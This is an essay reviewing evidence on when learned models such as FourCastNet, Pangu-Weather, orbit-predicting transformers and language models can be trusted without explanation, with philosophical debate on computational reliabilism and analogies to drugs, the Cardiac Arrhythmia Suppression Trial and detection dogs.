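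They trained separate versions of the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another excluded every period with tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the stronger part of the usual five-point scale. Other versions excluded these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

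All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong storms anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The usual score did not reveal this failure. The version had trained on plenty of weaker cyclones, which follow the same physical laws. A physics-based model also has trouble with the strongest storms, because their cores are small compared with its grid boxes, but its equations of motion stay the same as the wind gets stronger.

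The versions that had lost strong storms in only one ocean did better in that ocean, which suggests that the network could apply what it had learned in one region to another. Similarly, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of April 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such forecasts may be possible when the new event resembles past extremes elsewhere. So FourCastNet had learned more than a list of local weather patterns, but not a law that holds for storms of every strength.

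Removing the storms from the training data shows cause and effect more clearly than the record studies can, because the researchers changed nothing else. But the experiment used one older network, and developers of current models don't remove strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near the cyclones than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that another learned model, WeatherNext Cyclones, gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025, so its four-day forecast of a storm's path, strength and size would be about as accurate as a competitor's three-day forecast.

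Those models had many strong storms to learn from, and the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones added a database of historical cyclones to its training data. The models' success is therefore consistent with FourCastNet's failure. A forecaster has good reason to rely on these models for storms like those of recent decades, but less reason to do so for a storm stronger than any on record.

One remedy is to create such storms artificially. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model. The altered storm turned west toward the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, and its lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's (normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa). Developers could train learned models on storms like this, but what those models learned from them would be only as reliable as the weather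 model that produced the storms.

### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Besides scoring a model's forecasts, researchers can test whether it responds to a disturbance as the real atmosphere would. Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran such tests on Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*.

They began with the average weather of a season. Average weather isn't real weather, so the network would normally change it even without a disturbance. To prevent this, they calculated the change that the network makes to the average in one step, and subtracted it at every step:

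next state = N(present state) − [N(average) − average]

Here N is the network. If the present state is the average, everything cancels and nothing changes, so any change must come from the disturbance the researchers add.

One experiment introduced an area of low pressure about 5.5 km above the Pacific, with no wind to go with it. Air should begin to flow toward the low, and in the northern hemisphere the Earth's rotation should then turn it to the right until it blows around the low instead of into it. After one hour, the network produced a wind of about 5 m/s toward the low. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 m/s and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost entirely around the low.

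The timing is also reasonable. The Earth's rotation slowly turns the direction in which a long pendulum swings, and at 40° north a quarter turn takes

24 hours / (4 × sin 40°) ≈ 9.3 hours

The wind made most of its turn in six hours, so the two are of the same order. When Hakim and Masanam moved the low pressure to the equator, where this effect disappears, the wind turned more slowly.

The other experiments also gave realistic results. Gentle heating in the tropics sent waves through the atmosphere toward both poles, and a disturbance over the North Pacific grew into storms with weather fronts. A weak low over the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below that of its surroundings. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from a run in which the low had grown quickly, the storm died out, as it should, because hurricanes get their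 energy from condensing vapour.

Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of each local disturbance spread outward at plausible speeds. They had expected each disturbance to affect the whole world at once, because nothing in the training prevented it. The finding is evidence that the network had learned physical regularities that apply to conditions unlike its training data.

But the agreement was mainly qualitative, and Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Mechanics predicts that longer pendulums swing more slowly, but it also predicts that a 1 m pendulum takes 2.0 s. Even the cubic gets the qualitative trend right between 0.2 and 1 m. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and Hakim and Masanam found sudden jumps in the rate of change where one network took over from another. If all four had learned the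 same law exactly, there would have been no such jumps.

Pangu-Weather passed these physical tests but missed 82 per cent of the heat records and 94 per cent of the cold records in the comparison by Biegert and colleagues. A network can respond realistically to moderate disturbances and still forecast extremes poorly.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Nobody can write down the complete law that a perfect weather-forecasting network should have learned. Planetary motion is a simpler case, because the law is short and, in a simulation, known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones.

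The model's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. If it had made them by computing the force of gravity, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict that force. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the correct forces for our own solar system as examples, but its predictions of the rest were poor.

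They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, as Naser did for concrete, to search for the rule behind its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search instead found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, speeds and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the search method did not cause the errors.

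Force may be an unfair test, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, just as the mass cancelled in the pendulum formula. The positions therefore contained much better information about each planet's acceleration than about the force on it. This may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain why several of the formulas left out distance, since the force should still have weakened with distance.

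The experiment shows that near-perfect predictions don't imply that a network has learned the law that generated its data, but it doesn't show that the predictions were untrustworthy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits very accurately as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so a network could predict their positions well from the shapes of their orbits. The results are good evidence for relying on this network to predict positions in similar solar systems, but not for using it to calculate a spacecraft's path between the planets.

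Vafa and colleagues tested how the network behaved on new tasks but didn't examine every calculation inside it, so it might also contain something like Newton's law in a form that extra training didn't bring out. They note that other researchers did recover the law of gravity from a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion, which is a case of adding theory to a learned model.

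They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where missing masses can't be the explanation. They trained several networks on lists of moves, and about 90 per cent of the moves the networks rated most likely were legal. But when they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, although the reconstructed board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information needed to choose a legal move but lost some of the other information about the board.

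This matters most when developers reuse a network for a new task. In the Othello tests, networks whose answers depended more on the actual board also did better on such tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces. A user who only needs the next move might never notice the difference.

### Language models and the limits of formulas

Language models are a different case because their training text explicitly states physical laws, but they may still use a formula where it doesn't apply. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 72 physical effects, mostly from atmospheric science.

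One problem concerns the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps. If the concentration rises from *C*₀ to *C*, the extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface is about

5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀) watts

For small increases, a straight line is a good substitute:

5.35 × (*C* − *C*₀)/*C*₀ watts

From 280 to 290 parts per million, both give about 0.19 watts. If the concentration doubles to 560, the straight line gives 5.35 watts and the logarithm gives 3.71. The straight line is then 44 per cent too high, although nothing about the number itself looks wrong. These are some other examples from the study:

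| Standard calculation | Why it fails | Its answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the heat supplied to snow melts it | Snow below 0 °C has to warm up first | 38.9 mm of melt | 28.2 mm |
| Stokes' formula for a falling particle | The particle is so small that it slips between air molecules | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| A weather radar displays the true wind speed | The wind is too fast for the radar's range | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |

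For each effect, Ran and colleagues wrote four versions of the problem: one in which the standard formula holds, an almost identical one in which it doesn't, one that warns that the formula fails, and one that supplies the right formula.

The tests covered 16 set-ups of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the standard formula didn't hold. Between 32 and 69 per cent of the wrong answers were within 2 per cent of the standard formula's result, so in many cases the models had probably used that formula anyway. The warning raised accuracy by no more than about 8 points, while supplying the right formula removed most of the accuracy gap.

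The models' stated judgements often had little effect on their calculations. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the larger models in the study, said that the standard formula was invalid for 32 per cent of the problems outside the formula's limits and 6 per cent of those inside. But its wrong answers matched the standard formula's result about half the time, whether it had rejected or accepted the formula. People make a similar mistake, as when the engineers who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows design noticed that its proportions were unprecedented but still accepted the calculation.

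### Training on answers alone

Ran and colleagues then trained two smaller models by rewarding them only for correct final answers. On 46 new problems that required noticing a formula's limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 2 to 17 per cent and Qwen3.5-9B's from 35 to 55 per cent.

For the effects they learned to calculate, however, the models got worse at identifying when the standard formula applied. The researchers measured this as the share of problems outside the limit on which a model rejected the formula, minus the share inside the limit on which it rejected the formula. The difference fell by about 10 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 15 for Qwen3.5-9B.

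A model can improve its answers in this way without learning where a formula stops working. If it always uses the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide, it will be right for both small and large increases without having to learn where the linear formula fails. Similarly, a physicist who used relativity for every calculation wouldn't need to know the speed at which Newton's formula becomes inaccurate. Ran and colleagues could not tell whether the trained models used the more general formula every time or had learned to choose between formulas.

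The loss was avoidable. After training that also rewarded correct judgements about whether the formula applied, the difference was 25 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B than after training on answers alone. These gains were on effects absent from the training problems. A developer who wants a model to recognise a formula's limits therefore has to test and reward that ability separately from the answer.

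The leading commercial models did much better, solving 97 to 99 per cent of the same 46 problems when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. With this reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent. So some language models can apply a formula within its limits. But these were textbook problems with known answers, and high scores on them are weaker evidence about limits that nobody has yet written down, such as the flutter limit of suspension bridges before 1940.

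## Is reliability enough without an account of why a model works?

The network that predicted planets' positions without using Newton's law was still almost always right. An astronomer who used it for similar solar systems could cite its excellent record, but she couldn't explain why its predictions came true. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be justified in believing those predictions. Computational reliabilism is the best-known argument that she could be, although its main defender requires more than a good record.

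### Two definitions of a justified belief

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) compares two answers. One, which he calls transparency, is that a person is justified in believing an output only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reason to think this account is correct. For example, if a program diagnoses flu, the doctor might need to know that it relied on the patient's sneezing and headache.

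On Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, the doctor is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. Its makers must also have designed, coded and maintained it with the help of *reliability indicators*, which are methods, measurements and practices that count in favour of its reliability. The doctor would not need to know which symptoms the program used, but the program would have to be right about such patients most of the time.

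Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not just a count of past successes. An algorithm that has been right twenty times by luck isn't reliable in this sense. But nobody can observe a tendency directly, so a person might depend on a reliable algorithm without any evidence that it is reliable. Justified trust, as defined here, also requires good reasons, though some philosophers would call her belief justified without them. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, read computational reliabilism as requiring both that the process be reliable and that its users be able to say why they think it is. The indicators supply those reasons.

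### The microscope and the drug search

Durán explains the indicators with a microscope, whose reliability has three kinds of support. He sorts the indicators for algorithms into three similar types.

| Type of indicator | Microscope | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Makers build and calibrate it using the laws of optics | Developers measure its errors, validate it on new data and use methods with a good record |
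| Scientific practice | Observers already know something about what they are looking at | Developers build in established concepts, theories and expert knowledge |
| Social assessment | Trained scientists can accept or reject a reported observation | Other researchers test, debate and try to repeat the results |

His example of success is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19 in early 2020. It searched a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, so it used a good deal of biology. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on who should take it.

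Durán also imagines a version that finds the same drug from data alone. He thinks researchers should not take its suggestion at face value but could be justified in believing it after clinical trials. This seems right, but then the justification comes almost entirely from the trials. A search that was wrong nine times out of ten could still be useful if trials caught its mistakes. Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that a model's own reliability matters much more when nobody can check each output in time, as in some safety systems, or when users need to know how many cases it missed.

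### A classifier that claimed to recognise criminals

Durán's example of failure is the network that reportedly identified criminals from their faces. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on just over 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network had an AUC of 0.954.

Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly. But an AUC, as in the sepsis studies, measures only how well the scores rank one group above the other. The share classified correctly also depends on the threshold and on how common criminals are.

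If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.954 allows a threshold that classifies about 88 per cent of each group correctly. In a city of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are criminals, the network would flag 880 criminals and 11,880 other people. It would be right "most of the time", because it would classify about 88 per cent of the city correctly. But only 7 per cent of the people it flagged would be criminals, so a police officer who believed that everyone it flagged was a criminal would usually be wrong. A definition of reliability therefore has to specify which outputs must usually be true.

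To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the two original groups of photographs differed in some way the network could detect, but the difference may not have been in the faces. If the groups had been photographed with different cameras, the network could have learned to recognise the camera, and its accuracy would still have fallen when the labels were randomised. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing, but this test can't show whether they succeeded.

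Durán denies that the network's outputs are justified. He argues that developers can produce high accuracy by carefully choosing data and settings, and that it is circular to justify an output with the same functions that produced it. The circularity objection is weak if the accuracy comes from a held-out test, which compares the outputs with labels the network did not produce. His main reason is better: whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network used no knowledge of any of them. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks it unlikely to have scientific merit, however well it predicts.

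This creates a problem for his own view. Suppose the network were right about 95 per cent of the people it accused, wherever the police used it. If its outputs were still unjustified because it used no criminology, then reliability would not be enough, and computational reliabilism would need a lot of theory added to it.

Durán can avoid this problem if background knowledge counts as evidence about reliability. What counts as a crime differs between countries and changes when laws are repealed, without any change in people's faces, so we have little reason to expect a link between faces and convictions to hold in other places or later years. The labels are also doubtful, since some people in the criminal group were wanted but not convicted, and some people without convictions may have committed crimes. On this reading, the fault probably lies in the data, and an outsider with background knowledge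 can suspect it before anyone runs a new test.

### Why the usual grounds for trust may not apply

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. But he argues that this justification can't be the kind that past success provides, or the kind they have for trusting instruments or experts.

He rejects the past success of deep learning as a whole as grounds for trusting a network, because nobody has a record of all the networks that failed during development. A particular network's score on held-out data is more relevant, but he thinks it is not enough. Networks with equal scores can behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. Many real quantities also have *fat-tailed* distributions, with extreme values much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a network may often meet unusual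 cases that its test didn't include.

This argument is convincing when conditions change but too strong when they stay the same, because the statistical bounds from random tests then hold however strange the inputs are. Fat tails cause more trouble when the size of an error matters. If one mistake in a million does more harm than all the others together, a test of 10,000 cases will probably miss it.

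Duede then considers instruments that work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas, and that electron frees others until there is enough charge to detect. People can trust such instruments without understanding them. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before modern chemistry, and Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction. Duede thinks this trust was justified because a stable physical process connected the instrument to the world, and users could find its limits by experiment. A neural network's output depends on a learned function instead of such a process.

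Computer simulations and neural networks both work by calculation, but users of a simulation know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. People can see every arithmetic step in a neural network without knowing which principles, if any, those steps apply.

The contrast with litmus is less sharp than Duede suggests. Once trained, an image classifier is also stable and will normally give the same answer to the same picture. The important difference may be how many things affect the result. A few experiments are enough to map the behaviour of litmus because it responds mainly to acidity, whereas an image classifier responds to thousands of pixels in combination, and no practical number of experiments could cover all the combinations.

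Experts differ from both kinds of instrument because they have reasons for what they say. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true, but in Duede's view this is acceptable only if someone has checked the proof. Even if a network had reasons, nobody could check them. Requiring checkable reasons is a high standard for some kinds of expertise. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example in which an expert bird-watcher recognises a flycatcher at a glance. She is justified even though she can't describe the mental process behind her judgement, while a novice who guesses correctly is not. An image classifier's skill is more like hers than like a mathematician's ability to prove a theorem.

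Duede tentatively suggests that researchers could justify relying on networks by studying them through observation and experiment, as they would any unfamiliar part of nature. He mainly means techniques for explaining a network's behaviour, which he admits are not yet robust. Grote and colleagues complain that he doesn't say what the new kind of reliability would be, apart from better tools of this sort. But studying networks by experiment has already had some success. Researchers removed the strongest storms from FourCastNet's training data and found a limit that its ordinary score had not revealed, without needing to understand its internal calculations.

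Scorzato is more demanding, arguing that people must be able to interpret a model before they can plausibly assess its reliability. Infinitely many models will fit any amount of data and disagree about the next case, so every estimate of error rests on assumptions. He thinks the assumptions behind a deep network are too complex to assess properly. Random testing avoids most of those assumptions while conditions stay the same. Scorzato's argument is stronger when conditions change, because the tester must then assume something about what the network responds to.

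### Over what range should reliability be measured?

Dragonflies find water by looking for polarised light. Smart and colleagues mention that the insects often land in pools of oil, which polarises light even more strongly than water, and get stuck. The method is very reliable in places without oil but much less reliable near an oil spill. Any single belief belongs to many different groups of cases, and the method that produced it may have a different success rate in each, which philosophers call the *generality problem*.

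Suppose a hospital tests a network on 10,000 scans, and a doctor then has to interpret a new scan of a child, taken on an old machine. The figures in this example are invented.

| Range of cases | Scans tested | Correct | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 95% | ±0.4 points |
| Patients on the old scanner | 400 | 80% | ±4 points |
| Children on the old scanner | 20 | 60% | ±21 points |
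| This exact scan | None | 0% or 100% | Unknown |

The widest range hides the problem with the old scanner. But the narrowest range is useless, because a network that always gives the same answer to the same scan is either always right about it or always wrong. By that standard, every correct output would come from a perfectly reliable process, even one the network got right by luck.

Buijsman's local answer, which counts only circumstances similar to the actual ones, lies between these extremes. As Grote and colleagues describe it, a similarity measure determines which cases belong to the range, and the range must be large enough to show that the network's success on the actual input is not an accident. This rules out a range of one scan, and it also means the doctor shouldn't rely on the 95 per cent figure. She has little evidence about the most relevant range, because it contains only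 20 tested scans.

She also needs to know which similarities matter. She has no equivalent of the Reynolds number, so she has to know, or find out, that the scanner's age affects the image. Buijsman's proposal therefore often requires some account of the subject, though not of how the network works.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only some places. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but hospitals there could not simply rely on Watson's reputation in the United States, which was partly exaggerated.

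### Who is relying on the model, and how much is at stake?

Computational reliabilism depends heavily on experts and established practices. Grote and colleagues object that this presupposes a well-ordered field, in which people already agree on how to use a model and evaluate its results. Learned models often disrupt such agreement. Judges, for example, disagree about how far they should rely on risk scores. If this objection is right, the theory may assume the understanding of models that it was supposed to provide.

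Durán could reply that his indicators are provisional and that researchers can correct them. Correction works well in weather forecasting, where temperature readings soon show whether a forecast was right, whatever forecasters think of learned models. It works less well in criminal justice, because nobody finds out what a person in prison would have done if released, and an arrest after release depends partly on where the police look for crime.

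*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three other problems. One is how the properties that supposedly make a process reliable would justify its results. Durán leaves this largely open, without explaining how an indicator confers reliability or how much weight each indicator should have when they conflict. If one network has a better test score but another comes from a more careful team, his theory gives no way to calculate which deserves more trust.

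Alvarado also objects that a device's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability, and that errors can be opaque too. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree. They propose giving independent certifiers a "construction model" of each system, which lists its main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. The certifiers could then look for likely errors without having to trace how the system produced each output.

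Schmidt and Blatt also point out that what a user believes depends on the user as well as the machine. They discuss a robot being developed to help police and rescue workers investigate places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen displays "door, 100%", a new user may feel certain, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed to show radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could wrongly believe a room contaminated by a gas is safe, even when the map is working as designed.

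A true output can mislead people in the same way. Durán describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients had received. Doctors assumed it compared patients given the same care. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low scores could have put them in danger.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that acting on a true output brings a benefit *G* and acting on a false one causes a loss *L*, compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the output is true is greater than

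*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from acting on a false output equals the benefit from acting on a true one, the output needs to be more than 50 per cent likely to be true. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the output must be more than 99 per cent likely to be true.

Some philosophers deny that stakes can affect whether a belief is justified. They could say that the officer is equally justified in believing "this room is 95 per cent likely to be safe" whatever the danger, and that the danger should affect only whether she enters. Both views lead to much the same advice for someone who has to decide whether to rely on the map.

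### When a correct prediction is not a sufficient reason

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable process can justify a belief without explaining it. They argue that people who use opaque models have in effect already adopted this view. But they deny that such a process *morally* justifies decisions that seriously affect someone's life.

Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores a prisoner's risk of committing another crime. Such a model might accurately predict how many of 10,000 similar prisoners police will arrest again, but it can't explain why a particular prisoner is likely to be among them. The prisoner also can't challenge its prediction or give it information about his circumstances that it wasn't designed to use. Smart and colleagues think that people must also be able to contest such decisions, and that someone must be accountable for them. They would have the same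 objection to a face classifier that worked.

They propose meeting these requirements with human procedures around the model. An appeal panel could hear the prisoner's case without understanding the model's calculations, as long as it had other evidence and the power to overrule the score. So answering the moral objection doesn't always require people to understand the model, but the objection shows that accuracy alone can't justify every use.

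### What science asks of a theory

Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, observe that machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by how well it predicts held-out data. In natural science, accurate prediction may be insufficient because physicists also expect a theory to explain several kinds of data and to fit with other well-supported theories. For example, they accepted general relativity quickly partly because it resolved conflicts in the existing theory of gravity, even though it explained only a few new measurements.

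Hogg and Villar also claim that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted new data as accurately as Kepler's, and that scientists preferred Kepler's because it fitted with other new ideas. This is a poor example, because the tables Kepler published in 1627 were much more accurate than earlier ones. But their general point doesn't depend on it. Edwin Hubble's contemporaries would not have learned that the universe is expanding from a network that predicted how fast distant galaxies are moving away.

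Hogg and Villar think scientists can use some tools without understanding how they work. Astronomers make precise measurements with infrared detectors without knowing in detail how the materials work. They also use learned models to remove the Milky Way's glow from maps of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Because they want to subtract the glow rather than explain it, a tested model that does this accurately is enough.

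Other scientific uses are riskier. Researchers sometimes train an *emulator*, a fast learned substitute for a computationally demanding simulation. Hogg and Villar imagine two experiments that rely on an emulator, one with an expected result and one with a surprising result. Repeating either analysis with the full simulation would take a lot of computation, so researchers will probably check only the surprising result. If an emulator error happens to support the accepted theory, nobody may look for it.

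A model can also be accurate enough for one scientific purpose but not for another. Suppose a network estimates the ages of 10,000 stars with a random error of about 10 per cent per star and a systematic error that adds 2 per cent to every estimate. For a single star, the 2 per cent hardly matters. Averaging all the stars reduces the random error to 10/√10,000, or 0.1 per cent, but the average is still 2 per cent too high. An astronomer could justifiably use these estimates to choose a young star to observe, but not to estimate the group's average age to within 1 per cent.

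## Do poorly understood biological systems set a precedent?

Astronomers can rely on infrared detectors without knowing in detail how the materials work, partly because they can calibrate the detectors against known sources. Doctors have relied for much longer on drugs they didn't understand. Police officers rely on dogs, and patients rely on doctors who can't always say how they reached a diagnosis. If this trust is justified, people might be able to trust a neural network in the same way.

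### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and swelling. In 1949 John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania, and psychiatrists still use it to steady mood, although nobody is sure how it works.

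The philosopher Alex John London used both drugs in a 2019 argument about medical AI. He thinks people expect experts to explain their decisions because experts in fields such as structural engineering can. Structural engineers know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Knowledge of the causes of disease is much less complete, so a finding that a treatment works is often more reliable than the theory meant to explain it. London concludes that doctors shouldn't reject an accurate model merely because nobody can explain its outputs. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

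The record of drug development supports his low opinion of medical theories. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although their developers usually had a biological reason to expect them to work. For a long time, surgeons also preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials showed the theory was false.

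London's other example has since become less clear. He cited the repeated failure of drugs aimed at amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Two drugs that remove amyloid have modestly slowed the disease in large trials, so the theory behind them may be partly right, though doctors needed the trials to learn this.

### How trials replace an explanation

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison, often a dummy pill. Random assignment tends to balance the two groups in age, diet, genes and everything else, including causes of illness nobody has discovered. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is probably the reason, and researchers can conclude this without knowing how it works.

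A randomised trial can provide stronger evidence about a treatment than a held-out test can. A held-out test might show that a model correctly predicts which patients will die, but a trial can show whether treating them keeps them alive.

A trial supports using a drug only at the doses and in the kinds of patient it tested, much as the tests behind the Dittus–Boelter formula support using it only for certain fluids and flows. These limits are especially important for lithium, because the useful dose is close to the harmful one. Doctors commonly aim for between 0.6 and 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and poisoning becomes a serious concern above about 1.5, so patients need regular blood tests. Doctors also know that the kidneys remove lithium, which is why dehydration and some common painkillers can raise the level. They can't explain why the drug steadies mood, but they can predict when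 a usual dose will become dangerous, so lithium is less of a black box than the comparison with neural networks suggests.

Trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three puts its frequency below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean 1,000 cases among a million users. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm after they approve a drug, and companies sometimes run further trials. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in 1999. Its designers had used biologists' knowledge of how aspirin works to make it gentler on the stomach. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a further trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

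London wants similar rules for learned models. Hospitals would use a model only for tasks where it had been shown to be accurate, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it as conditions change.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, however. A psychiatrist can't explain how lithium works, but she can explain why she prescribed it to a particular patient, for instance because he has bipolar disorder and trials included people like him. If a network recommends lithium for him and a different drug for his neighbour, nobody can explain that choice. A trial could still show that patients do better on average when doctors follow the network's advice, but it would be more like a test of a doctor's judgement than a test of a drug.

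### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test this. The researchers first gave the drugs to patients openly, to find out whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed them in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned those patients to continue on a drug or to take a placebo. By March 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs. The table uses the final counts in *Mortality and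 morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | On encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. An individual doctor would have little chance of noticing it. With 20 such patients on the drugs, she would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7, and she would have no similar untreated group to compare them with. She would also see their heart recordings improve.

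Extra beats were a good predictor of death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. The test the drugs had passed measured suppression of extra beats rather than survival. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that researchers continued to compare a third drug, moricizine, with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths.

The trial showed that the doctors' theory was wrong but did not supply a better one. According to the 1991 report, the mechanisms behind the extra deaths were still unknown. This is good evidence for London's view that a careful test can deserve more trust than a plausible explanation, but we can infer much less from it about theories such as mechanics. The doctors assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, which nobody had tested, whereas engineers had tested the laws behind a beam calculation on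 many other systems.

A medical AI model's accuracy can be as misleading as the heart recordings were. A sepsis model such as Epic's could identify the right patients and still save nobody if its alerts came too late or doctors ignored them.

### A detection dog in court

In 2006 William Wheetley, a police officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. At a second stop, Aldo signalled again and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Harris argued that Aldo's signal had not given Wheetley good enough grounds for the first search.

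The Florida Supreme Court agreed, because Wheetley had not kept full records of how often Aldo was right on patrol. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which FindLaw reproduces. It held that a dog's good performance in a certification or training programme can be enough reason to trust its alert, as long as the defendant has a chance to challenge the evidence.

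The Court reasoned that controlled tests measure a dog's reliability better than field records do. If a dog on patrol misses drugs, the officer usually never learns of the mistake. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course and a 40-hour refresher, and he practised for four hours a week. According to his training logs, he always found the hidden drugs.

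But a controlled test can't show how often an alert on the road is right, because that also depends on how common the target is, as it did for the network that was said to recognise criminals. If a dog signals at 95 per cent of cars that contain drugs and 5 per cent of cars that don't, 95 per cent of his alerts will be right where half the cars contain drugs, but only 28 per cent where one car in fifty does. An officer needs field data, however imperfect, to know which situation is closer to his own. The Court was also deciding only whether there was a "fair probability" of finding evidence, a much lower standard than a jury needs to convict.

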